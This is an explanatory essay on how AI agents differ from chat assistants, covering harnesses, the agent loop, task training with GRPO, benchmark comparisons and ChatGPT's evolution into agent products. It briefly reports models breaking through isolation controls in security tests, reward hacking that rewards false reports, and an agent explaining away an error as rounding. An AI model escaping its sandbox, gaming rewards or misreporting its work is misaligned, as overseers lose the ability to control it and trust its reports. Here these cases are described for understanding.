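# AI agents and chat assistants: an improved tool or a new kind of system?

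## What are a chat assistant and an agent made of?

A chat assistant is a program that answers a person's messages in ordinary language and then waits for the next one. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made the form familiar. An AI agent is a program that takes a goal from a person and works towards it by opening files, running other software or sending messages. It checks the result of each step and continues until it treats the job as finished. Both can use the same language model, and people disagree about how different they are. In November 2025, TRT World quoted a report by researchers at MIT and the Boston Consulting Group that described agentic AI as a "new class of systems". In the same article, Milind Tambe, a Harvard computer scientist who has studied software agents for three decades, recalled that researchers in the 1990s saw no perfect dividing line between agents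 and other software.

The question matters to users, evaluators and lawmakers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts, says agents carry heightened risk because a person can ignore bad advice, but an agent may already have acted on its mistake. Evaluators need to know what they are scoring. On one programming test, the same model completed 2% of the tasks inside one piece of surrounding software and 12% inside another. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) uses this comparison to argue that test reports should describe that software. Lawmakers have to decide who a duty falls on. The European Union's AI Act has rules for AI models and AI systems, but no category for agents. The European Commission tells companies that an agent will "typically" contain a general-purpose model and count as a system,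 but that it cannot be more precise because people use the word "agent" for such different things.

### From predicting text to answering messages

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It consists of layers of simple calculating units, and each connection between units has a numerical strength called a weight. During training, an algorithm compares the network's predictions with real text and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The finished model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words, each with its own number), produces a likely next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process.

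Predicting text well takes more than knowing which words tend to occur together. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a document that contains the question "What is 347 × 28?" and the first line of a worked solution. To continue the solution correctly, a network must have learned long multiplication.

This first stage of training doesn't make the model answer people, so developers get answers by having it continue a dialogue between a user and a character called the Assistant. They put the person's message in the user's part, and the model writes what the Assistant would say next. Marks and colleagues describe an early version from 2021 that began with fourteen sample conversations in which the Assistant was helpful, so that the most likely continuation was another helpful reply. Developers now also train the model further on such dialogues to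 make the replies they prefer more likely.

A turn is everything the system does between one human message and the moment it stops. In the simplest chat assistant, a turn is a single reply. The model keeps nothing from one turn to the next. When the person writes again, the software sends the model the whole conversation, including earlier replies, with the new message at the end, which makes the conversation feel continuous. The context window limits how much text the software can send. It is the largest number of tokens, input and output combined, that the model can handle in one call.

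### The parts of an agent

The text that a model produces can also be a request to other software. The developer lists the available tools in the prompt, such as ones for reading a file, searching the web or sending an email, and gives each tool's name, description and permitted inputs. The model can then produce a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in the inputs. *How tool use works*, a developer guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says, "The model never runs anything on its own." Separate software reads the request, carries it out and adds the result to the conversation. Tools let the system look up today's prices or the contents of a private database. They also let it change things outside the conversation, such as a database record, whereas a model without tools can only describe how to make the change.

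A system that makes one tool call and then answers is still close to ordinary chat. The larger step is the agent loop. After each result the software queries the model again with the longer text, and the model produces either another tool call or a message for the person. A message with no tool call ends the turn. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of OpenAI's programming agent by one of its engineers, notes that a single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. The main product is often the code that the agent has changed on the person's machine, and the closing message merely hands control back. (Companies count differently here. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives the name "turn" to each pass through the loop, so a job that OpenAI counts as one turn may be dozens in Anthropic's figures.)

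The loop lets a later step depend on an earlier result. An ordinary program can do that too, if its programmer foresaw the case. Gruppetta (2026), in *What makes an AI agent different from a chatbot?*, gives the example of sorting a folder of photographs, one of which has no date. A conventional program might contain a rule for undated photographs, such as comparing them with similar ones. In an agent, the model chooses that comparison after the system encounters the undated photograph. The photographs may end up in the same folders either way, so an observer could tell the two apart only by knowing how the system arrived at each step.

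Many chat assistants already contain a small loop. When Claude searches the web, Anthropic's servers can run several searches in a row, up to a fixed number of rounds, before the user sees any of the reply. Aalto University's course page *From Chatbots to Agents* accordingly presents the subject as a spectrum.

The software around the model is the harness. It runs the loop, supplies the tools and enforces permissions, which are the rules for which tool calls go through automatically, which wait for a person's approval and which the harness refuses. The harness returns a refusal to the model as text, like any other result, and Claude usually then tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. Many harnesses also have a sandbox, a technical barrier that limits which files and networks the agent's actions can reach. Gertler and colleagues insist on distinguishing permissions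 from the sandbox, since each can fail while the other holds. For example, an agent inside an intact sandbox can still destroy work there that nobody authorised it to touch.

Long jobs reach the limit of the context window because every file the agent opens and every error message it receives stays in the transcript. When the window is nearly full, the harness replaces the older part of the transcript with a summary, a step called compaction. The summary can omit details, including instructions the person gave at the start, so Anthropic advises developers to put lasting rules in a file that the harness inserts into every request.

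Memory across days or weeks works in much the same way. The harness keeps notes, task lists or past results in files or a database, and copies what seems relevant back into the prompt. The weights do not change, so an agent that "remembers" last month's accounts has a file about them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) likens the context window to short-term memory, a scratchpad to working memory and a database to long-term memory. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) distinguishes three things that can persist: remembered conversation, a task record that allows work to resume, and authority. For example, an agent could keep a valid password long after compaction had removed the reason for giving it one from the context.

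In every case so far, a human message has started the system, but a harness can accept other triggers. OpenAI gives the example of a task that runs every weekday at nine, reads the day's calendar and the relevant emails, and prepares a short brief for each meeting. The instructions forbid it to send messages or change events, and OpenAI suggests running it once by hand before adding the schedule. Paying users of ChatGPT can also have activity in Gmail, Slack or the code-hosting site GitHub start a task, and OpenAI asks them to review the trigger, the condition and the prompt when they set it up. These triggers are convenient because work can begin while nobody is at the keyboard, but that also means nobody may be there to notice a bad first step.

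An agent's tools can include one that starts another agent. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), for example, has commands to start helpers, list them, wait for them and stop them. In Anthropic's version, a helper begins with a fresh conversation, runs its own loop and returns only its final reply. A helper can read two hundred pages and add only one paragraph to the main transcript, which saves space in the context window. But the main agent sees only that paragraph, so it will not notice a mistake that the paragraph leaves out.

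### One request, followed through both

Suppose a bookkeeper at a small firm has 38 invoices for November that do not add up to the total in the ledger. The bookkeeper types, "Find out why this month's invoices do not add up."

A chat assistant without access to the files can only give advice. It lists common causes: an invoice entered twice, a missing credit note, tax that only one side includes, a misplaced decimal point. The list is sensible and contains the right answer, but the bookkeeper still has 38 invoices to check.

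An agent gets the same sentence, along with tools for reading files and running short programs. Its harness lets it read the ledger but not change it.

| Pass | What the model produces | What the harness does, and what comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A call to list the files in the November folder | It lists 38 invoices and a ledger. |
| 2 | A call to open the ledger and a few of the invoices | It returns their text. The ledger's total is €45,621.25. |
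| 3 | A short program that adds up the invoices, and a call to run it | The program crashes on the amount "1.250,00". The error message comes back. |
| 4 | A new version that also accepts the German way of writing numbers, and compares each invoice with its line in the ledger | The program runs. The invoices total €46,870.00. One line disagrees: invoice 2291 is for €1,250.00, and the ledger has €1.25. |
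| 5 | A message to the bookkeeper, with no tool call | It shows the message and the loop ends. |

According to the message, the whole €1,248.75 gap comes from invoice 2291, where a person or program probably mistook the German thousands separator for a decimal point, and the ledger line needs correcting.

The crash in the third pass did not end the job, because the harness treated the error as one more result. Harnesses commonly do this. Strands Agents' *Agent Loop*, the documentation of a toolkit for building agents, describes the same arrangement, and Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* gives developers a flag for marking a result as an error. The model could still have mishandled the error by writing a program in the fourth pass that skipped the unreadable amount. That program would have run without errors, put the invoices at €45,620.00 and left a gap of €1.25, which the model might have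 explained away as rounding in its final message.

The bookkeeper could also have reached the right answer through the chat assistant, by pasting in the ledger, asking for a program, running it, pasting back the error and running the second version. The same model would have produced much the same text. The bookkeeper would have done the harness's job of passing each result back to the model, and would have seen every step before it happened, whereas with the agent the bookkeeper sees the steps afterwards, if at all.

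The closing message also needs checking against the files. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a job from its outcome, the state of the world when the job ends. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the test is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. In the invoice example, the bookkeeper can check the message by opening invoice number 2291.

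### The model and the system

The word "AI" can mean either a model or a system. The model is the trained network with its weights, and the system is the model together with its harness and permissions. The EU AI Act makes a similar distinction in Recital 97, where a model is an essential component of a system but becomes a system only when combined with further parts, such as a user interface. Zhu and Cai also consider the environment in which the system acts and the person or institution that delegates authority to it. They point out that a strong model may have no authority to do anything, and that somebody may give a weak model broad credentials.

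Many statements are true of only one of the two, the system or the model inside it. "It cannot alter the ledger" was true of the bookkeeper's agent because of a setting in the harness, and changing that setting would make the statement false without changing any of the model's weights. "It remembers our suppliers" may be true of a system with a memory file, but it is false of the model.

The same is true of safety claims. Gertler and colleagues write that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke through isolation controls during internal security tests and compromised parts of the company's research systems and those of third parties. OpenAI had run the tests without the safeguards of its public products. On a test it developed afterwards, its models' measured tendency to attack systems outside their task could fall more than a hundredfold under the harness and instructions of a released product.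 The figure is preliminary and applies only to that test, but a difference this large makes it hard to say how safe "the model" is without describing the system around it.

Courts and regulators have also had to deal with the boundary between model and system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) discusses AlienChat, a Chinese chat application whose developers a court convicted of producing obscene material. The court placed the fault with the developers rather than the underlying model, because components they had added around the model had caused it to produce the material. When Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023, by contrast, the data protection authority objected to the personal data used to train the model. It let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures for users, which changed the system but may well have left the data in the model's weights.

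The boundary between the model and the harness is also less clear in engineering than in definitions. Anthropic has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs that used Anthropic's own formats for certain tools, including those for editing files and running commands. It reports that Claude uses these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same thing. Some of the performance that seems to come from the harness therefore comes from the model's weights.

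## Is the change in the model or in the software around it?

Developers can improve an agent by training the model on tasks, which changes its weights, or by improving the harness, the software around the model. They usually do both at once, so it is rarely possible to tell which change raised a test score. Researchers have tried to separate the two effects by varying one part while keeping the other fixed. The history of ChatGPT allows a rougher comparison, because OpenAI sometimes changed the product far more than the model.

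### Rewarding a reply and rewarding a result

To train a chat assistant, developers ask people to compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. They train a second network, called a reward model, to predict those choices, then adjust the language model's weights so that its replies score higher. The reward comes after a single reply and depends only on the text, without anyone testing whether the advice works.

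Reinforcement learning on tasks gives the model a job, lets it act through a harness and rewards the result. If the job is to repair a program, the reward can depend on whether the program passes its tests after the last edit. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes this as harder than training on human or AI feedback because the environment is complex and changes, the jobs are long, and rewards are rare and late.

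Some early systems fell between these methods. In OpenAI's WebGPT (2021), a version of GPT-3 searched the web and collected quotations before it answered, but the training signal still came from people comparing finished answers. In 2022, researchers at Princeton and Google published ReAct, which worked largely without extra training. They showed a model a few examples that alternated written reasoning with actions and their results, and the model continued the pattern.

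*Agent World Model* (2026), which trains agents in artificially generated software environments, shows how developers now convert a long run into a reward. Software checks the format of every tool call, and a malformed call ends the run immediately with a reward of −1. If the run ends normally, a language model, aided by code, judges whether the agent completed the task, which determines the reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that compares several attempts at the same task, then updates the model's weights. According to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, GRPO and its variants have become the dominant algorithms for training agents.

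Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the bookkeeper's invoice problem. Two attempts find invoice 2291 and earn a reward of 1, and six fail and earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. GRPO gives each attempt an "advantage", which is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation:

- For a successful attempt, (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ 1.73.
- For a failed attempt, (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58.

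The algorithm then shifts the weights slightly, so that every token the model wrote in a successful attempt becomes more likely in the same context and every token it wrote in a failed attempt becomes less likely, in proportion to the advantage. Developers normally leave error messages and file contents out of this calculation because the model did not write them.

All the tokens in an attempt share one advantage. If a failed attempt contains four good steps and one fatal one, the update makes all five less likely. Such errors average out only over many attempts. *Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation* (2026) makes the same criticism of existing methods, which reward the outcome and give little guidance about the steps in between. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the weights don't change. The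 method can therefore improve the model only if it already succeeds sometimes.

Somebody also has to be able to check the result. Tests can check a computer program, but most office work has no such test. *Reward Engine* (2026) gives the example of a weekly report that lists a completion rate of 92% when the source data give 78%. The report passes a check that the file exists, and it may well pass a language model's review of the whole document. A model trained on either check would be rewarded for a wrong report. This kind of failure is known as reward hacking, and *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, calls it the common failure in training agents.

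Training on rated replies and training on tasks use similar arithmetic. Both use a score to make some of the model's own text more or less likely, and a single rated reply is in effect a run with one step. They differ in what the model practises. On tasks, it runs into crashed programs, missing files and the consequences of its own earlier mistakes, and it scores higher when it recovers from them. A model that has only had its replies rated gets much less of this practice.

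### Changing one part at a time

The clearest comparison of harnesses comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton project that runs many models on the same tests. One of the tests, CORE-Bench Hard, gives an agent the code from a published scientific paper. The agent must install the software the code needs, run it and answer questions about the results. HAL used its own harness, CORE-Agent, until the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini submitted results from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, HAL's account of what followed in December 2025, gives scores for four Claude models in both harnesses.

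| Model | In CORE-Agent | In Claude Code | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 33% | 47% | +13 |
| Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 51% | 42% | −9 |
| Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 44% | 62% | +18 |
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 42% | 78% | +36 |

The weights of Opus 4.5 were the same in both columns, and its score nearly doubled. The cost fell too, from about $169 to $87 according to HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard. (HAL later corrected grading errors, which raised the 78% to 95%, but the other figures in the table predate that correction.)

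Each column keeps the harness fixed and changes the model. Moving from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 adds 36 points in Claude Code but loses 9 in CORE-Agent. Someone who saw only the CORE-Agent column would conclude that Anthropic's newer model was worse at this work. The test has 45 tasks and each score comes from one run, so the small differences deserve some caution. The 9-point drop is only four tasks, but the 36-point gain is sixteen, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

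HAL offers two explanations without choosing between them. Anthropic may have tuned the 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have held a stronger one back. If Anthropic did tune the models, the improvement comes from the model and the harness together, since neither would produce it alone.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) makes the second explanation more plausible. METR, which evaluates AI models independently, compared commercial harnesses with its own on long, mostly technical tasks. One of its harnesses, a version of ReAct, is little more than a bare agent loop. Opus 4.5 did about equally well in ReAct and in Claude Code. When METR resampled its results, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples. For GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat METR's more elaborate harness, Triframe,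 in only 14.5% of samples. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Claude Code nearly doubled Opus 4.5's score in one comparison and did not improve it in the other. The two comparisons used different tasks, but they also used different baseline harnesses. *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, HAL's page on the model, also reports a score of 33% in HAL's general-purpose harness, which uses the same software library as CORE-Agent, so the two harnesses may share a weakness. If so, much of the 36-point gain could come from avoiding that weakness, and a plain loop without it might have scored nearly as high as Claude Code. Running METR's loop on CORE-Bench would settle the question, but nobody appears to have done it.

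On programming tests, models and harnesses make differences of similar size. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines the public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real faults in software. The best and worst harnesses were 19.4 points apart when used with the same model, and the best and worst Claude models were 22.8 points apart when used with the same harness. These gaps depend on which harnesses and models people submitted, so one very poor harness or very old model would widen the gap and exaggerate the importance of harnesses or models.

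*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, found that both the model and the harness, the software around it, affect scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which an agent installs tools, runs commands and edits files through a command line. A stronger generation of models often raised the score by more than 10%. Differences between harnesses, such as how they ran commands and when they stopped, also changed scores by well beyond the measurement error. The survey concludes that the harness alone cannot explain the results, because terminal agents still depend on the model for planning and debugging.

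The best harness can depend on who made the model. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents 21,730 times across nine models and nine tests. On a web-browsing test, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse harness and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. Harnesses written for a particular test also tended to beat a general one. On a small version of SWE-bench, for example, the specialised harness won 11 of 12 comparisons.

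Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used a larger set of HAL's data to examine what such leaderboards can establish. They measured reliability, the share of the relevant variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the things being ranked. A reliability of 1 means that new tasks and new harnesses would give the same ranking, while a value near 0 means that the ranking depends mostly on the particular test conditions. Across the nine tests, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for complete systems (a model in a particular harness), but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the models alone.

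Adding tasks hardly improves the reliability of a ranking of models. As the number of tasks grows, reliability approaches M / (M + P/h), where M is the variance from lasting differences between models, P is the variance from particular pairings of model and harness, and h is the number of harnesses. Only adding harnesses can shrink P/h. On the web-browsing test, which had two harnesses, unlimited tasks would raise reliability from 0.148 to 0.153.

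Hardy and colleagues also directly compared the effects of models and harnesses. Across all nine tests, they could not tell which made the larger overall difference, with a probability of about 50% for each. But there was an 84% probability that the harness had more influence than the model on which particular tasks a system solved. Two harnesses can therefore produce the same total score by solving different tasks, and a comparison of totals would not show this difference.

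### Do harness gains survive the next model?

If a harness mainly makes up for a model's weaknesses, its benefit should shrink as models improve. Hu and colleagues found this pattern in software fault repair. A more complex harness, OpenHands, beat a minimal one by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but by only 5.5 points with a stronger model. Most of these repairs are small and follow a familiar routine, which a strong model can complete without much help.

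They found the opposite on more open-ended work, such as writing a whole program from scratch, where only the stronger models could reliably use a complex harness. Structured tools for reading and editing files gave steady improvements, as did helper agents with a narrow job, such as testing the program. Compressing the context and adding general-purpose helpers could make the results worse. The next model may therefore make one part of a harness unnecessary and another useful for the first time.

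*HarnessX* (2026) describes a system in which Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly rewrites another model's harness. The weakest model, Qwen3.5-9B, usually gained the most. On GAIA, a test that combines web search with reasoning, it gained 17.1% from a starting score of 20.3%, while GPT-5.4 gained nothing because changes that would have fixed some of its failures conflicted with changes needed to fix others. But GPT-5.4 gained the most on a customer-service test where Qwen already scored 93.5%. The room left for improvement seems to predict the gain better than the model's general strength does.

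A harness can also stop mattering from one version of a model to the next. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether four models followed a bank's rules of conduct, using five harnesses with 156 cases each. Results varied with the harness for DeepSeek-v4-flash (p = 0.003) but not for its successor, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash (p = 0.92). The harness made a clear difference for another model, Qwen3.8-flash-next, which was right in 93.6% of cases when a reviewer checked its work and in 82.1% when it had to search for the bank's policy. The evidence that the harness affects some models more than others is only suggestive, since a direct test of this gave p = 0.07.

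Harness improvements can be too specific to work elsewhere. *MemoHarness* (2026) found that changes learned on one test carried over to some other tests but not all. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which automatically improved harnesses did not reliably beat simply spending the same budget on more attempts. If more attempts would have done as well, the new harness has probably made the model more consistent without extending what it can do.

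Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, tested this directly by having an automatic system improve a harness while the model stayed fixed. They then measured how often a single attempt succeeded and how many tasks the system solved at least once in many attempts. A harness that only makes the model more consistent raises the first figure but not the second.

On a test about Chinese criminal charges, the small model GPT-OSS-20B in its improved harness beat the much larger GPT-OSS-120B in a basic one by 16 points on a single attempt. With 64 attempts at each task, the larger model led 60% to 56%. In its original harness, the small model had solved 53 tasks at least once. In the improved harness, it solved 49 of these and 7 others. Its single-attempt score rose by 25 points, and 21 of those points came from the 49 tasks it could already solve sometimes.

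The result was different when the agent could look things up. One question was who produced the film *Blow Out*. The original harness repeated the question as its second search and never found the page it needed in 128 attempts. The improved harness searched for a name from the first search's results, reached the page 125 times, and gave the correct answer 122 times. Here the harness did extend what the system could do, because it gave the model information that the original harness had never retrieved. On the harder questions, though, a larger model in the basic harness still beat the small model in every improved harness that Kim and colleagues tried.

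A company that makes both the model and the harness can preserve some of the harness's gains in the model's weights by training the model to suit the harness, as Anthropic does with Claude's tools. HAL predicts that this will favour companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI over outside developers, who have to adapt their harnesses to each new model and can't train it.

### ChatGPT from 2022 to 2026

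ChatGPT began as a chat assistant, and by September 2026 OpenAI had turned it into a group of products that included several agents. The table lists the main steps.

| Step | Model | Tools | Permissions | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | None | Nothing to permit | A message |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | A new, unnamed model | Web browsers, a command line and connected apps, on a virtual computer | It asks before actions of consequence | A message; completed tasks can recur on a schedule |
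| Workspace agents, April 2026 | Codex; no new model announced | Files, code, memory and connected apps, in the cloud | Customers choose the tools and the steps that need approval | A message, a schedule or a request in Slack |
| ChatGPT Work, July 2026 | GPT-5.6, released the same day | Adds a built-in browser and, on a desktop, the user's own files and apps | The user sets access and approvals; a second model reviews important actions | A message, a schedule or an event |
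| Dots, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, released 26 days earlier | A cloud computer for each agent and over 4,000 apps | Read-only access during unrequested research; automatic review of sensitive actions | As before, or none |

In the second step, the model and the tools changed together. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes a system that combined two earlier products, one for operating websites and one for writing long research reports. OpenAI reported large gains on tests, but the comparisons don't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the tools. On FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, the new agent scored 27.4% with a browser and a command line, while the older models it beat had neither and could only run short programs.

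One result in the same announcement does isolate the effect of the tools. On a test of spreadsheet editing, ChatGPT agent scored 35.3%, or 45.5% when OpenAI let it edit the spreadsheet files directly. The earlier model GPT-4o had scored 17% or 18%, depending on the spreadsheet program, and people scored 71%. Direct editing added about ten points, but even without it the agent scored about twice as high as GPT-4o, probably because both the model and the harness were better.

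Later in 2025, OpenAI separately changed what triggers the work by launching Pulse, a feature that prepares a set of updates once a day from the user's chats, email and calendar. Simo introduced it for OpenAI in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, writing that most agents "still need to be told what to do". Pulse started work without a request, but it only produced things to read, whereas ChatGPT agent could buy groceries once someone asked it to.

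The workspace agents of April 2026 were mainly a change in the software around the model. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes shared agents that keep running in the cloud when nobody is logged in, and that a team can correct as it uses them. It quotes Ankur Bhatt of the software company Rippling as saying, "The hard part of building an agent is not the model." A customer would naturally see it that way, because Rippling gets the model ready-made from OpenAI and its remaining work is on connections to other software, memory and the user interface.

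ChatGPT Work again combined a new system with a new model, GPT-5.6, which came out the same day. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) says that ChatGPT Work can stay with a project for hours. Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026) recalls that an earlier agent, in OpenAI's Atlas browser, tended to stop after a few minutes. The announcement doesn't show how much of the increase in running time came from the model and how much from the system.

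Around this time OpenAI was planning a wider redesign. The Decoder's *OpenAI says "chat is dead" and plans to rebuild ChatGPT* takes its headline from a remark an unnamed senior employee made to the *Financial Times*. The remark is best read as a statement about what the company wanted to sell. When ChatGPT Work appeared, the desktop app still offered Chat beside it on every plan, including the free one.

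Dots are the best case for separating the model from the software around it, because the model came first. OpenAI's *ChatGPT kiadási megjegyzések* (2026), the Hungarian edition of its release notes, dates GPT-6 Astra to September 3. Dots arrived on September 29. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, reports that each agent has its own cloud computer, learns its owner's preferences from feedback and looks for ways to help when it has no task. When one early tester forgot to bill a publication, the agent noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for approval to send it.

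Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, compares Dots with ChatGPT Work, which could already spend hours on an assignment. He finds that Dots add constant background monitoring and a memory that follows the user from ChatGPT to Slack or Teams. OpenAI could supply both through the software around the model. It may have trained Astra with Dots in mind, and a weaker model might have been a nuisance if it looked for work all day. But people were already using Astra in early September, when it waited for instructions, and by the end of the month Dots, which ran on Astra, did not wait for them.

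The model can also change without changes to the software around it. According to OpenAI's *ملاحظات الإصدار* (2026), its release notes in Arabic, ChatGPT Work added another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on October 26, which users could choose from a list. The apps, schedules and approvals around it did not have to change.

Over the same period, control over permissions moved from the model towards the software around it. In July 2025, OpenAI relied partly on training ChatGPT agent to ask before making a purchase and to refuse bank transfers. This training makes a bad action less likely, but the model may still attempt one. When a Dot does research that nobody requested, its connections to the owner's apps are read-only, so any attempt to send a message through them will fail regardless of the model's training.

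### A chatbot in a loop, or a different model?

People who call an agent a chatbot in a loop are right about how it is built. METR's simple version of ReAct is such a loop, and Opus 4.5 did as well in it as in a commercial product from 2026. Since the ReAct method is slightly older than ChatGPT, the loop cannot account for most of the improvement in agents since 2022, and much of it must come from the models. HAL's scores support this conclusion. On CORE-Bench Hard, the worst result for Opus 4.5 in any harness and at any setting is 31%, while the best for Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older and cheaper model, is 11%.

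This does not yet show that training on tasks made the difference, because newer models also had better data and more computing power in their first stage of training. To isolate the effect of task training, researchers have to compare the same model before and after it. Kim and colleagues summarise several such comparisons, and the results conflict. In a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, models trained on tasks succeeded more often on a single attempt, but the advantage shrank or reversed when both versions had many attempts. This suggests that training made the models succeed more often at tasks they could already sometimes do. Other researchers found that training let models do tasks they could not do before, for example when they could use tools to gather information in several steps. A further study found that the effect depended on what the first stage of training had covered and on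 how hard the training tasks were.

The way GRPO works makes the conflict less surprising. The model learns nothing from a task if every attempt fails, so training begins with tasks it can already do occasionally. The model could still learn to do new tasks indirectly, if a habit it learns on easier tasks, such as checking a file before editing it, also helps on harder ones. Such habits have more chances to help when the model uses tools.

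Even if task training only made rare successes common, the model would be different for practical purposes. A person in a chat can reject a bad answer and ask again, but an agent that works overnight often gets only one attempt, so a success that would have come on the fortieth try doesn't help the person using it.

A model trained as a chat assistant can also keep behaving like one when it runs in a loop without a user. METR noticed that GPT-5, running in Codex on a fully automated test, often finished with a short report to a nonexistent user, including offers such as "If you want, I can also commit these changes to git." METR suspects that the model did not recognise its situation. The harness may also have contributed, since OpenAI designed Codex for programmers who check in on the work.

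The two views are therefore strongest on different questions. Whether an agent finishes a long job depends heavily on the weights, which task training probably improves for this purpose, though by an uncertain amount. What starts the agent, which accounts it can reach and what it retains from earlier work depend mostly on the harness. GPT-6 Astra in a 2022 harness would be a very good chat assistant but could not open a file. GPT-3.5 in the harness of a Dot would probably finish very little work, even with a computer, thousands of apps and permission to look for tasks.

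## Which properties separate an agent from a chat assistant?

GPT-3.5 in the harness of a Dot would count as an agent under some definitions, because it would have tools, a trigger and permission to act. Other definitions require the system to complete tasks by itself, which GPT-3.5 would rarely manage. Researchers were arguing about how to define an agent long before language models could use tools, and many now grade systems on several scales instead of classifying each one as an agent or not.

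### The dispute in the 1990s

In 1995, the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings called the question of what an agent is "embarrassing" for people who worked on agents (quoted in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, 2025). In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (1996), Franklin and Graesser compared ten definitions then in use. One, from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defined an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser objected that if reading input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting, every program is an agent.

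Franklin and Graesser's own definition is stricter. An autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and by acting affects what it will sense later. Nobody else has to feed it input or use its output. A payroll program doesn't qualify because its output doesn't normally affect what it reads next, and because it runs once and then waits for someone to call it again. An ordinary spell checker doesn't qualify for the same reasons, though one that corrects text as it is typed might. A thermostat does qualify, which Franklin and Graesser accepted as the kind of odd result that definitions produce at the extremes.

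By these conditions, the ChatGPT of 2022 is closer to the payroll program than to the thermostat. It stops after every reply, and a person has to supply each message and use the answer. The bookkeeper's invoice agent meets them, at least while it is running, because the error message it dealt with in the fourth pass came from the program it ran in the third.

Franklin and Graesser also held that a system is an agent only in relation to an environment. A robot with only visual sensors, for example, is not an agent in a dark environment. Similarly, a language model can be an agent in one harness but not in another.

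### OpenAI's and Anthropic's definitions

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". The language model has to manage the workflow by choosing the tools, detecting when the work is complete and handing control back to the user if it fails. The guide therefore excludes simple chatbots, even though they contain a language model. However, most people would call its first code sample a chatbot. The sample is a "weather agent" with a single tool for looking up the weather and instructions to talk to users about it.

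OpenAI's *Building agents*, a page for developers, defines an agent more loosely, as an AI system with instructions, guardrails (rules about what it should not do) and tools for acting on the user's behalf. A system that only answers questions is not an agent, but becomes one when a developer connects it to other systems and it acts on the user's requests.

Anthropic defines agents by who decides the steps. They are systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage" and keep control over how they accomplish a task. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes this definition alongside OpenAI's.

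OpenAI's looser definition and Anthropic's can classify the same product differently. Suppose a customer-service program handles every complaint in the same three steps: a language model classifies the message, ordinary code looks up the order, and the program issues a refund if the order qualifies. The program fits OpenAI's looser definition because it acts on other systems at the customer's request, but it doesn't fit Anthropic's because a programmer fixed the steps in advance. A research tool that spends an hour choosing its own searches and then returns a report fits Anthropic's definition. It is hard to say whether it fits OpenAI's looser one, since all it does for the user is answer a question.

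Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, states that "there is no consensus on what defines an agent" (quoted in Raji and Bashir, 2026, *Towards Agentic AI Governance*). The framework instead lists common features, such as independent planning and action over several steps towards a goal that a user has set.

### Grading systems instead of sorting them

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, deliberately avoided a yes-or-no definition. In their account, a system has more agency the more it has of four characteristics, especially in combination:

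- Underspecification is how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it.
- Directness of impact is how far its actions affect the world without a person in between.
- Goal-directedness is how far it acts as if its makers had designed or trained it to achieve a measurable objective.
- Long-term planning is how far it makes decisions that depend on one another, or predictions that reach far ahead.

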